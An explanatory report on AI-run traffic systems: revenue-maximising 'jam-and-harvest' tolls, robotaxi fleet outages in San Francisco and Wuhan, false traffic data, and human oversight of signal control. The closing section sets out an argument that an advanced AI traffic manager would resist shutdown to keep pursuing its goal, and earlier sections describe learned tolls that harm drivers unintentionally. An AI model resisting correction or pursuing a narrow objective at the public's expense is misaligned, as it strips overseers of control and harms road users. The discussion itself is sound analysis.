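*Revenue Maximizing Dynamic Tolls for Managed Lanes* (Göçmen, Phillips and van Ryzin, 2015) found that the most profitable tolls slow the free lanes. In a strategy the paper calls "jam-and-harvest", the operator sets the toll so high before the rush hour that almost everyone takes the free lanes, which fill up. When the rush begins, the toll lanes are nearly empty and drivers will pay a lot to escape the jam.

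Suppose drivers will pay 50 cents for each minute saved, and the toll lanes can take 3,000 cars an hour. In the hour before the rush, the toll lanes save each driver six minutes, so the operator can charge $3 and earn $9,000. In the rush hour they save ten minutes, so the operator can charge $5 and earn $15,000. If the operator instead charges $100 in the first hour, nobody pays. The extra 3,000 cars clog the free lanes, and the toll lanes now save 20 minutes in the rush hour. The operator can then charge $10 and earn $30,000, which is $6,000 more than the original total for both hours, while everyone in the free lanes loses an extra ten minutes.

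The study simulated ten miles of State Route 91 in Orange County, California, with five free lanes and two toll lanes, using traffic data from 2009 to 2011. The table compares average daily revenue under four ways of setting the toll.

| How the operator sets the toll | Eastbound | Westbound |
|---|---|---|
| To earn the most from the next cars to arrive | $125,157 | $167,325 |
| By a fixed hourly schedule that anticipates the rush | $153,087 | $171,831 |
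| By such a schedule, adjusted to current traffic | $168,058 | $181,680 |
| With perfect knowledge of the day's traffic | $179,444 | $210,698 |

Eastbound, the fixed schedule earned 22 per cent more than the short-sighted toll in the first row, and the adjusted schedule earned 34 per cent more. Tolls stayed around $3 in quiet periods, then rose steeply a few hours before the afternoon peak, in several cases to the study's limit of $100. The westbound gains were only 3 and 9 per cent, probably because the rush there is less pronounced. In simplified traffic patterns, planning ahead raised revenue by less than 3 per cent when demand peaked at 8,000 cars an hour or fewer, but by up to 66 per cent when demand stayed at 10,000 for several hours.

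An operator could therefore jam the free lanes without any AI, using a timetable published the day before. A learning system could find this strategy even if nobody at the company intended it.

The revenue figures are less certain than the basic mechanism. The highest westbound toll on the real road in June 2011 was $9.75, so how drivers in the model respond to a $100 toll is a guess. The model also kept total traffic fixed, whereas real drivers could leave earlier, take another road or stay at home. Göçmen and colleagues doubt that this would change the general pattern, because rush hours persist even on roads with high tolls.

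### Tolls learned by trial and error

Pandey, Wang and Boyles (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Pricing of Express Lanes*, trained software to set tolls in simulations of two Texas roads with express lanes, LBJ in Dallas and MoPac in Austin. Every five minutes, the software could set the toll at each entry point to between 10 cents and $4. The researchers trained one version to maximise revenue and another to minimise the total travel time of all drivers, including those in the free lanes.

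| Road | Objective | Revenue | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBJ, two hours | Revenue | $4,718 | 1,396 hours |
| LBJ, two hours | Travel time | $254 | 642 hours |
| MoPac, three hours | Revenue | $18,740 | 9,618 hours |
| MoPac, three hours | Travel time | $655 | 4,022 hours |

On the LBJ lanes, the revenue version earned $4,464 more, and drivers lost 754 more hours. Cook and Li estimate that the average I-405 driver would pay $20.40 to save an hour, and at that rate the lost time is worth about $15,400. The toll money passes from drivers to the operator, but the lost time benefits nobody. On MoPac, the difference in travel time is nearly seven minutes per vehicle across 49,273 vehicles.

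The objective caused most of this harm, and reinforcement learning added little. The researchers also tuned a simple rule for revenue, which adjusts the toll according to the number of cars in the toll lanes. Total travel time on LBJ was almost as long as with reinforcement learning, at 1,357 hours. They also found revenue easier to learn than travel time, because the software gets immediate feedback on the money each toll brings in. A designer who chose the objective that trained most reliably could easily end up choosing revenue.

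Maximising toll revenue and minimising travel time don't always conflict. On a test road with one entrance and one exit, tolls that maximised revenue made total travel time only about 1 per cent longer, because the free lanes jammed early whatever the toll.

Pandey and colleagues tried to prevent jamming on LBJ by subtracting $3,000 from the reward if the free lanes ever held over 700 more cars than the toll lanes. The system learned to stay within the limit in seven of ten training runs, the best of which earned about $2,800, but a city would need a more dependable method. The researchers also rewarded revenue and short travel times together, with weights that valued an hour of drivers' time at about $5.70 or $7.55. (The paper gives these as hours per dollar, but its formula makes them dollars per hour.) At any value above that range, the best toll is the one that minimises travel time,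 so an operator that valued drivers' time at around $20 an hour would have no reason to jam this road.

### What a toll contract can prevent

A contract can rule out some of these tolls. *Toll Regulation*, part of the Texas transport department's agreement for the toll lanes on Interstate 35W, sets a cap of 75 cents a mile that rises with inflation. The cap is now $1.15 a mile, according to TEXpress Lanes. After the first six months, the operator may exceed the cap only under rules that depend on how busy the toll lanes are. For a section with two toll lanes, the rules are roughly as follows.

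| Traffic in the toll lanes | What must happen to a toll above the cap |
|---|---|
| Over 3,300 cars an hour, or slower than 50 mph | It rises by up to 25 per cent |
| 2,500 to 3,300 cars an hour, faster than 50 mph | It stays the same |
| Under 2,500 cars an hour, faster than 50 mph | It falls by up to 25 per cent |

A toll above the cap can rise only while the lanes are full or slow, and has to fall when they are quiet, so the operator can't use a $100 toll to empty the lanes before the rush. But below the cap, the operator can charge what it likes. The LBJ simulation produced jam-and-harvest with tolls of $4 or less, so a price cap alone may not prevent it. The rules also take no account of speeds in the free lanes, where the harm occurs. *Against Jam and Harvest* (Miller, 2026) argues that the risk depends on one clause missing from the concession contract, and some of these contracts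 run for 99 years.

Caps can also make a toll lane worse by stopping the price from rising enough to keep it clear. The Thomas Jefferson Institute, a think tank, describes capped express lanes in South Florida where drivers paid $7 to travel at 52 mph at 3:30 pm, but $10 to travel at 35 mph at 6 pm. In Cook and Li's model, raising the I-405 maximum toll from $10 to $12 would increase the benefit to society by another $1,700 a day. A rule that cuts the toll when the lanes are quiet avoids this problem because it still lets the price rise when they are full.

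### Whether any real road does this

There appears to be no documented case of a toll road operator deliberately jamming the free lanes. High tolls and fast, half-empty toll lanes are weak evidence of this, because they can have other causes. The economist Bryan Caplan wondered why the private operator of I-66 in Virginia charged so much that few drivers paid. Ma points out in *The Hidden Constraints on HOT Lanes* that the contract penalises the operator if average speeds in its lanes fall below 55 mph, and requires it to share revenue with the state once its returns are high enough. Both terms encourage the operator to keep the lanes emptier than it otherwise might.

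Speeds alone are not enough to identify jam-and-harvest either. TEXpress Lanes reports peak speeds of about 70 mph in its toll lanes and 45 mph in the free lanes. Jam-and-harvest would produce that gap, but so would a well-run toll lane beside a busy road. A better test is whether the toll rises before the rush while the toll lanes still have plenty of room. The Texas contract requires monthly reports of tolls, speeds and traffic in the toll lanes, so the state could compare these with its own measurements from the free lanes.

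### Whose time is worth more

Pricing also raises the question of whether an hour of one person's time should count for more than an hour of another's. Economists define the value of time as the amount someone would pay to save an hour of travel. Suppose ten drivers who value their time at $30 an hour are waiting at one approach to a junction, and 25 who value theirs at $10 are waiting at another. Delay costs the first group $300 an hour and the second $250. A traffic manager that maximises the total value of time saved gives the green light to the ten drivers. People with higher incomes can usually pay more to save time, so the rule tends to favour a smaller number of richer people.

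There is a reasonable case for such weights. A plumber on the way to a burst pipe loses more from a delay than someone out for a drive, and counting every person equally ignores that difference. In principle, the ten drivers could also pay the others $250 for their lost time and still be $50 better off.

On a toll road, drivers pay to go faster, and the state can spend the money on everyone. At the traffic light, however, the ten drivers get the green light without paying, and the other 25 wait longer without compensation. What people would pay also depends on what they can afford. A cleaner who will lose her job if she is late again may offer less for ten minutes than a banker on his way to lunch. Equal weights avoid this problem, and a city can still give priority to ambulances and buses through a separate rule that the public can see and debate.

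The usual American benchmark values drivers' time almost equally. According to Cook and Li, the US Department of Transportation values an hour of local personal travel, including commuting, at half the median hourly wage. In the Seattle area in 2019, that was about $16.50, whatever the driver's income. At that rate, an hour of delay costs the 25 drivers about $411 in total and the ten about $165, so the larger group gets the green light.

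Differences between commuters may also be smaller than the example suggests. Cook and Li estimate that 90 per cent of I-405 drivers value an hour of their time at between $17.16 and $22.59. If a system weighted drivers by these values, ten at the top of the range would count for more than 13 at the bottom, but less than 14. Lorries and business travellers probably differ more.

Their study also found that tolls can help people on low incomes, although critics call express lanes "Lexus lanes" because they expect the rich to benefit at everyone else's expense. The poorest quarter of I-405 drivers gained the most, about $5,000 a day in total, assuming that the state returned the revenue. These drivers tend to make longer trips on the road, and the time saved rises faster with distance than the toll does. Drivers on one of the shortest routes lost about $3,200 a day in total. The result depends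 heavily on where people live and how the software prices longer trips, so a different city could easily see the opposite.

The researchers estimated incomes by matching toll records to the median income of each driver's neighbourhood and the price of the car. A traffic manager that reads number plates could do the same. If its objective were total economic value, it might learn to favour expensive cars without anyone choosing that policy. Designers can prevent this by giving every person's time the same value in the objective and keeping income data out of the system.

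### What the system costs to run

Cities often buy adaptive signals to avoid retiming lights by hand. The National Academies' *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems*, a survey of agencies published in 2010, found that these systems shift labour from maintenance to operations, because skilled staff still have to supervise them. Agencies often did not realise this when they bought a system, and the disappointment could put them off expanding it. According to a handbook summarised by FHWA, agencies have also often misjudged how much maintenance signal systems need.

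Some agencies have switched off their adaptive signals. The National Academies report discusses the causes of "several" shutdowns but does not establish how common they are. The researchers first sent the survey to 42 North American agencies that ran adaptive systems, so it would tend to miss those that had already given up. U.S. DOT's *Be sure to conduct a detailed evaluation* (2012) concludes from the same survey that agencies should evaluate a system in detail before installing it and that publicity can raise expectations too high.

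A system can be worth far more than it costs and still lose its funding. Suppose new signals at one junction cut a 20-second delay by 13.5 per cent, the same percentage as in Boston. This saves 2.7 seconds per vehicle. For 20,000 vehicles a day, that adds up to 15 hours a day, or about $90,000 a year at $16.50 an hour. If the system costs $15,000 a year to run, the benefits are six times the cost. But drivers get the benefits a few seconds at a time, while the city's accounts show only the $15,000, so the system is easy to cut when budgets are tight.

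The calculation is also generous, because it values a saving of 2.7 seconds that few drivers would notice and assumes that the saving lasts. If detectors fail and nobody repairs them, or if extra traffic fills the junction, the benefit shrinks while the running costs continue.

Dependence on one supplier can raise those costs. Suppose a city has 500 junctions on a system that works only with its maker's own cameras and software, and the annual fee rises from $5,000 to $8,000 a junction, adding $1.5 million a year. If replacing the system would cost $30,000 a junction, or $15 million in total, switching to one with the old fee would take ten years to pay for itself. The supplier can make the same calculation when it sets the fee. The city is in a stronger position if it owns its traffic data, buys equipment that works with other software, and keeps a usable set of ordinary signal plans.

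### Why estimates of congestion cost differ

The economic value of any traffic system depends on how much congestion costs. The two American estimates mentioned at the start, $1,480 and $131 per person each year, differ by a factor of 11. Different definitions of delay and different values for time can produce much of a gap like this, even when the traffic data are the same.

A ten-mile commute that takes 20 minutes in the rush hour would take ten minutes at a speed limit of 60 mph, so by that measure the delay is ten minutes. A road usually carries more cars at a moderate speed than when it is nearly empty, so an analyst might instead treat 45 mph as normal, which reduces the delay to 6.7 minutes. Another might count only the delay that a well-chosen toll could remove, perhaps three minutes. The table shows what each definition implies for someone who makes the trip 500 times a year.

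| Delay counted | Yearly cost at $20 an hour | Yearly cost at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All time above the speed-limit trip | $1,667 | $833 |
| Time above the trip at 45 mph | $1,111 | $556 |
| Time a good toll could save | $500 | $250 |

The highest estimate is nearly seven times the lowest. The ratio rises to 13 if one estimate is per commuter and the other is per resident, because half of residents don't commute by car. Estimates can also differ in whether they include fuel, pollution and freight delays.

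The first definition is the usual one, but it exaggerates what a city could gain. Building enough road for everyone to drive at the speed limit at eight in the morning would cost far more than the time saved is worth. The narrower definition is closer to what policy can achieve, but it requires a model of how drivers would respond to a toll.

Better signals can recover only part of the cost of congestion. *Intelligent Transportation Systems for Traffic Signal Control*, an old US Department of Transportation brochure, attributes about 10 per cent of traffic delay on major roads to signal timing. If that share holds in a city of a million people, perfect timing would save at most $148 million a year by the higher estimate of congestion cost and $13 million by the lower one. An AI traffic manager that cost $20 million a year could look like an excellent investment by the higher estimate but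 would lose money by the lower one, even if it worked perfectly.

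## Vehicle fleets and failures that spread across a city

A single evening when traffic stops across a whole city barely affects an estimate of what congestion costs in an average year. Driverless fleets make such evenings more likely because many vehicles depend on the same software, support staff and phone networks. Fleet coordination uses a central system to decide which vehicle collects which passenger, what route it takes and where it waits between trips. This can shorten waits and reduce wasted driving, but it also means that one problem can affect every vehicle at once.

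### Separate breakdowns and shared faults

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables many vehicles or junctions at once. Separate breakdowns can stop just as many vehicles over a year, but they rarely coincide because each has its own cause.

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars on the road. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in any hour, independently of the others, about one car an hour stops. Ten or more would stop in the same hour only about once in a thousand years. A shared fault, such as a bad software update, could stop all 1,000 cars at once. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any hour, it would happen about once every 14 months, even though it would stop an average of only 0.1 cars an hour, a tenth as many as the separate breakdowns.

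An operator that publishes only the average would report 1.1 stops an hour instead of 1.0, and few people would notice. The operator might also plan its rescue service around the average. If a tow truck needs half an hour per car, two trucks can clear four cars an hour, which is plenty for separate breakdowns. After the shared fault, they would need more than ten days to clear the stopped cars. Spare cars wouldn't help, because they run the same software.

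The shared cause can also lie outside the vehicles. A power cut or a flood can stop many cars that are all working as designed.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, told the state's Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns (Waymo, 2026). Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits at the junction until someone answers.

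The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, they began sending many more requests for confirmation than usual. Answers came late, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area affected by the power cut. The company logged 1,593 stops there that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and crews had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars when it writes of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company explained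 that just over 800 cars entered the area, so some stopped more than once.

The figure is an imperfect measure of the disruption. It includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting in an ordinary jam, and leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes, although a busy junction can lock up in less time. The cars were also fairly good at crossing dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 that day.

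The weak point was the shared pool of remote workers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 of them for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. Such a pool can quickly fall behind. Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 cars each reach a junction where the traffic lights are out every two minutes, and ask for help at one such junction in five. They send 80 requests a minute. If the staff can answer 40 a minute, the queue at first grows by 40 cars a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off at 400 stopped cars, each waiting ten minutes for an answer. If the cars asked for help at only one junction in ten, the same staff could roughly keep up.

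Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests for help from cars there, and an alert warns its staff when requests about dark traffic signals surge. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo's filing does not list the network failure among the causes, but in a longer power cut such a failure could leave cars unable to ask for help.

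The stops delayed emergency crews. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials described an ambulance that lost 40 minutes and robotaxis that blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut, according to SFCTA. City staff rang Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that a car was blocking a fire engine. An operator can count its own stops precisely without knowing how they affected other people. In its January filing, Waymo declined to speculate about the effect on emergency crews and mentioned only two cars that crews had moved by hand.

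Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" in The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*. He said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo told the hearing that it had not done so immediately because its protocol is to take passengers to their destinations.

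Withdrawing a fleet also takes space. At 6 metres each, 829 cars need about 5 kilometres of free kerb. The depots were not a reliable place to send cars, because Waymo's facilities had lost power too. Waymo had begun sending cars back at about 3 pm because of the outage, two hours before the requests piled up.

Both state regulators began looking into the outage. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles was drafting standards for remote drivers. Waymo at first treated the number of stops as a trade secret, then released it on 30 January, nearly six weeks after the power cut.

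### Wuhan, March 2026

On 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began to receive calls at around 9 pm about driverless taxis that had stopped in the road, including on elevated highways, according to the trade site EVMagz. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. The reports mention no power cut or storm.

Police gave a system malfunction as the preliminary cause of the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan but did not say how many vehicles were affected, according to The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026). Reuters (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of cars hit from behind, though no injuries were reported.

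That outcome was partly luck. If 100 stationary cars each block a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, a total of 1,000 drivers a minute come up behind a stopped car. On an elevated highway, those drivers are travelling at speed, and passengers who get out of the stopped cars have nowhere safe to stand.

Apollo Go's customer service blamed network problems, and Baidu had given no official explanation when EVMagz reported this. The remedy depends on the cause. If an update to the cars was at fault, Baidu could send future updates to a few cars first. If a central server failed, the cars must be able to pull over without it. A second phone network would help only if the first one failed. China's regulators acted more broadly and stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

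### Later failures in 2026

Several smaller incidents followed in the United States. On 4 July, crowds and unexpected road closures after a fireworks display trapped around a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some stood for so long that their batteries ran out. Human drivers were stuck in the same jam, but a robotaxi with a flat battery remains an obstacle after the crowd leaves.

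On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways the following week, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city that had them, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Cars that share software can make the same error wherever they meet the same situation, whereas a human driver who drives into roadworks in San Francisco doesn't make that mistake more likely in Miami.

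Shared software also makes errors easier to correct. Later that month, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs the traffic. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the recall was a software update, so the cars stayed in service. No one can retrain every taxi driver in a country this way. An update can spread a new fault just as fast, so it makes sense to send it to ten cars before the other 990. This precaution works for faults that show up on an ordinary day, but it would not have caught the problem of San Francisco's overloaded support desk, which had coped with smaller power cuts.

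Flooding problems have been harder to fix. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and it later paused service in Atlanta when another did the same. On 18 November it paused service in San Francisco after cars had stopped at flooded junctions and blocked them, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A rule that reduces the risk of a car driving into deep water and endangering its passenger can easily increase the risk of it stopping and blocking the street, and vice versa.

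Suspending the service keeps more cars from getting stuck, but it also leaves passengers without transport. San Francisco can manage without a few hundred taxis. If a driverless fleet carried a fifth of a city's trips, a pause in heavy rain would send all those passengers to buses and private cars when driving conditions were at their worst.

### Why a cautious stop can block a street

Engineers define an automated vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it can operate, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Mantouka, Vakrinou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Vehicle Traffic* that highly automated vehicles must be able to carry out a "minimum-risk" manoeuvre by themselves when they leave that domain. This often means stopping.

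For a single confused car, stopping is usually sensible. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and other drivers can generally get round it. The risk to everyone else grows quickly with the number of stopped cars. If a share p of a city's street blocks is impassable and an ambulance has to drive along n blocks, then

chance of meeting a blockage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an ambulance has to travel 20 of a city's 2,000 blocks, a single robotaxi blocking a street has a 1 per cent chance of being on its route. If 100 robotaxis each block a different street, the chance that at least one is on the route is about 64 per cent. These figures assume that the blockages are scattered at random and that the crew keeps to its planned route. In practice, crews can take another route, but stalled cars tend to gather on the busy roads that ambulances use most.

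A human driver who is in the way can respond to a siren, a wave or a shout. San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides from the early days of driverless taxis in the city, contrasts this with driverless cars. It also reports that unexpected stops by Cruise, a rival of Waymo that has since closed, lasted from minutes to hours. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the 2026 hearing that firefighters can't always reach Waymo by phone, and that its remote staff sometimes can't move the car. The day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

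Stopped robotaxis can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. If car A can't move until car B does, answering A's request first achieves nothing. More central coordination would help here, because a system that tracks all the cars could work out the order.

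Operators can also change where cars stop. A car could pull in to the kerb before a junction it may not be able to handle, which would keep the lane open but slow the trip. An operator could limit how many cars may wait for help in one district and route other cars elsewhere once the limit is reached. Both measures require designers to treat a blocked street as a harm in its own right.

Waymo says that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. If that figure is right, the cars prevent a lot of suffering, and a few evenings of disruption may be acceptable. But the figure counts only crashes, so it leaves out any harm to a patient who waits 40 minutes longer for an ambulance.

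### Empty kilometres

A fleet that never breaks down can still slow a city by adding traffic. A taxi drives empty to each pick-up and often between jobs as well. If e is the share of its distance without a passenger, then

distance driven = distance with passengers / (1 − e)

If a taxi runs empty for 40 per cent of its distance, it drives 10 kilometres to carry a passenger 6. Someone who switches to it from their own car adds 4 kilometres of traffic, minus any distance they used to drive looking for parking, while someone who switches from a bus adds all 10.

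The 40 per cent figure is realistic, since the California Air Resources Board estimated that ride-hailing cars with human drivers ran empty for 38.5 per cent of their distance in the state in 2018. Driverless fleets could run empty less often, because a central system can match cars to passengers more efficiently than drivers who compete for fares. But they could also run empty more often, because a driverless car can keep moving all day, while human drivers have reason to park between jobs to rest and save petrol.

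The fleet's objective affects which of these happens. Operators have good reason to minimise pick-up time, because passengers choose the service that arrives soonest. If idle cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one, in kilometres, is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of idle cars per square kilometre. So an operator needs four times as many idle cars to halve the distance. The table gives the results for a city of 100 square kilometres in which cars travel at 15 km/h.

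| Idle cars | Average distance to the nearest | Time to reach the passenger | Driven each hour if idle cars keep moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 metres | 2 minutes | 1,500 km |
| 400 | 250 metres | 1 minute | 6,000 km |
| 1,600 | 125 metres | 30 seconds | 24,000 km |

The last improvement saves each passenger 30 seconds and adds 18,000 kilometres of driving every hour. If the idle cars park instead, they add no traffic while they wait, and the drive to each passenger gets shorter. A city can therefore have both short pick-up times and light traffic if the cars have somewhere to park, but an operator judged on pick-up time alone has no reason to pay for the parking. Cheap, quick rides may also lead people to travel more, as faster roads do.

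### Circling to avoid parking fees

Privately owned driverless cars could create a similar problem. In 2019 Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued that such cars would circle the streets to avoid parking fees. In his model, as few as 2,000 of them in downtown San Francisco could slow traffic to less than 2 miles an hour (Plautz 2019, *Study*).

Slow traffic gives owners more reason to let their cars circle instead of parking. Suppose parking costs $4 an hour and driving costs 25 cents a kilometre for electricity and wear. At 30 km/h, circling costs $7.50 an hour, so the owner would rather park. Below 16 km/h, circling is cheaper than parking, and at 3 km/h it costs only 75 cents an hour. Every car that joins slows the others and makes circling cheaper for all of them, so a jam can attract more cars. Millard-Ball compared this to drivers at airports who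 creep past the terminal so that they don't have to go round again.

His argument is about incentives in a model, and the cars he had in mind are still rare. It applies less well to robotaxis, because a taxi that crawls at 3 km/h earns nothing, and a company with 2,000 cars downtown would be jamming the streets its own passengers use. A company with 50 cars would bear little of the delay it caused, so the problem is likely to be worse with many small owners than with one large fleet.

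A charge for using the streets would restore the reason to park more reliably if it were based on time rather than distance. At 10 cents a kilometre, a car crawling at 3 km/h would pay only 30 cents an hour, and in the example above it would keep circling. A charge of $4 for each hour on the street would make parking cheaper than circling at any speed.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The best evidence that a small number of automated cars can improve traffic comes from an experiment on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, which dealt with jams that form without a crash or a bottleneck. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards along the road. In an earlier test with about 20 cars on a circular track, one automated car driving at a steady speed broke up such a wave and reduced fuel use by about 40 per cent.

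In November 2022, a group of American universities, working with carmakers and a state transport department, tested modified cruise control in real traffic. For a week, they sent 100 cars fitted with it into the morning rush. The controllers left room in front of each car and smoothed its speed, so that the car slowed early and gently instead of braking late. Nearly 300 cameras along about four miles of road recorded the cars and the traffic around them. The researchers estimated that vehicles near the controlled cars used 15 to 20 per cent less energy.

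This is an encouraging result for so few cars. If a road carries 6,000 vehicles an hour and each of the 100 cars passes once an hour, they make up less than 2 per cent of the traffic. However, the researchers used a model to estimate energy use from the camera tracks instead of measuring fuel, and a single week of data does little to rule out ordinary differences between mornings. The saving applies to traffic near the cars, so it would be smaller for the whole road. The result doesn't show that journeys became shorter.

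The design also avoided much of the risk that San Francisco and Wuhan faced. The cars received information about traffic speeds farther ahead, but each controlled its own distance to the vehicle in front, and every car had a driver. If the shared information had failed, the drivers could have continued their commutes as normal. A city can therefore get at least some of the benefit of a fleet without making every car depend on one control centre.

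### False traffic data

Any system that acts on reports from vehicles can act on false ones, which may come from a faulty sensor, an outdated map or someone who sends them on purpose. If one AI traffic manager serves a whole city, the same false reports can affect everyone who follows its signals and routes.

In 2018, researchers at the University of Michigan, including Henry Liu, simulated the effect of false data on an American prototype that timed traffic lights using messages from connected cars. False data from a single vehicle could cancel the system's whole benefit and leave traffic 23.4 per cent worse off than without it. The simulation tested one early design, and newer systems may resist false data better. But few designers of language-model systems for transport seem to have tried to build in such resistance, judging by the review by Conti and colleagues.

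Digital signatures, the most familiar defence, let the receiver check which device sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. They can't show that the content is true, because an approved device can still send a wrong position. To check the content, the manager has to compare it with an independent source, such as a detector loop in the road or a camera.

Designers can also limit the influence of any one report. Suppose 20 cars report a travel time of 3 minutes and a 21st falsely reports 60. The average rises to 5.7 minutes, nearly double the true figure, while the median, or middle value, stays at 3. A cap on how far the signal timings may change at once gives staff time to notice something odd and return to a fixed plan. The safety interlock still prevents conflicting greens whatever the data contain.

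These defences work less well on quiet roads, where one car may supply the only report. They can also reject true reports, because the first report of a crash looks as odd as a false one. A manager that discards that first report will keep sending traffic towards the crash. A safer response to a lone report is to check the nearest camera before rerouting anyone.

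## Human oversight and the rules that require it

Oversight is the ability to see what a system does, understand it in time and overrule it. A control room operator can check a camera before the AI traffic manager acts on a doubtful crash report, but only if the operator knows what the system is about to do. An override button is useless if nobody notices that people at one crossing have been waiting for two minutes.

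### Watching a thousand junctions

No team of operators can check every decision. If 1,000 junctions each run three phases in a 90-second cycle, the lights change phase 120,000 times an hour. Three operators who spent ten seconds on each change would check fewer than one in a hundred.

Operators therefore rely on summaries, such as a map that shows delay in colours. The map usually draws on the same sensors as the software, so the operators miss what the software misses. If a camera covers only the last eight cars in a queue, the operators also see a queue of eight. A crossing where nobody counts pedestrians has no colour on the map. To catch these errors, operators need information that doesn't pass through the software, from sources such as complaints, bus drivers' reports and visits to the street.

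When Boston's engineers tried out Google's suggested timings, they could find faulty equipment and reverse unhelpful changes because they decided on each change themselves and left it in place long enough to judge its effect. Supervisors cannot decide on and judge each change in this way when a controller revises its timings every few seconds.

The people in charge of a more advanced manager could be poorly informed too. McLean and colleagues imagined an AI road manager called MILTON and drew a network for it in which the human controllers receive information from only nine of the other 32 actors. The network reflects the researchers' assumptions, but it is plausible, and it would leave the controllers heavily dependent on MILTON's own reports of what it was doing.

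### Alarms and the time to act

Alarms can direct staff to the junctions that need attention, but when problems are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose two of the 1,000 junctions have a serious problem in any hour. An alarm that catches 90 per cent of problems and goes off wrongly at 2 per cent of healthy junctions produces about 20 false alarms an hour and fewer than two real ones. Over an eight-hour shift, staff get about 174 alarms, roughly one every three minutes, and only about one in 12 is real. Most people would soon start dismissing them.

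A stricter alarm might go off at only 0.2 per cent of healthy junctions but miss half of the problems. Staff would get about two false alarms and one real one an hour, which they could take seriously.

An operator also has to work out what is wrong in time to fix it. In the earlier example of two junctions 250 metres apart, the lane between them filled in a little over five minutes. If an alarm sounds when the lane is half full, the operator has about two and a half minutes to find the cause and change the lights upstream. That is feasible if the screen shows where the cars are coming from, but much harder if the screen shows only that the software has given the junction a lower score.

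More capable software may be even harder to understand. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON might combine some of its sub-tasks in ways that make no sense to the people working with it. They want controllers to have access to its data, simulations and plans. Access alone would not be enough, because controllers cannot read thousands of simulations during a traffic jam.

### Taking over by hand

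Operators lose skills they don't use. If a control room with 12 operators has to take over from the software twice a year, and one operator handles each takeover, each person does it about once in six years. They will probably do it in difficult conditions, because the software copes with ordinary ones. Regular drills would help, but they take up staff time that the system was supposed to save.

The operators' fallback plan can also go out of date. Say a city keeps a fixed plan with a 72-second cycle, set when a junction's busiest lanes carried 1,600 vehicles an hour. If the software fails after traffic has grown to 1,700, the old plan leaves 100 more vehicles queuing every hour, so a two-hour rush ends with a queue of 200. A test at three in the morning would confirm that the switch to the plan works, but operators would have to test it in normal weekday traffic to find out whether the plan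 can still handle the demand.

Without a workable fallback plan, a city may be unable in practice to switch off its AI traffic manager, even if it is free to do so. If switching it off added ten minutes to each of 500,000 daily trips, people would lose more than 83,000 hours a day. Officials who suspected that the manager was slowly making crossings more dangerous would be strongly tempted to leave it running while they investigated.

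### Could a traffic manager resist correction?

A city can lose control in these ways even if the software does not resist. Another argument holds that an advanced manager would try to escape control. It assumes that the manager has goals, that being corrected would hinder them, that the manager understands this, and that it has the means to resist. McLean and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a sufficiently intelligent agent will develop similar intermediate aims whatever its main goal, including avoiding deactivation, acquiring resources and improving itself. On this view, a manager whose goal is to shorten journeys would try to avoid being switched off because it could not shorten them afterwards.

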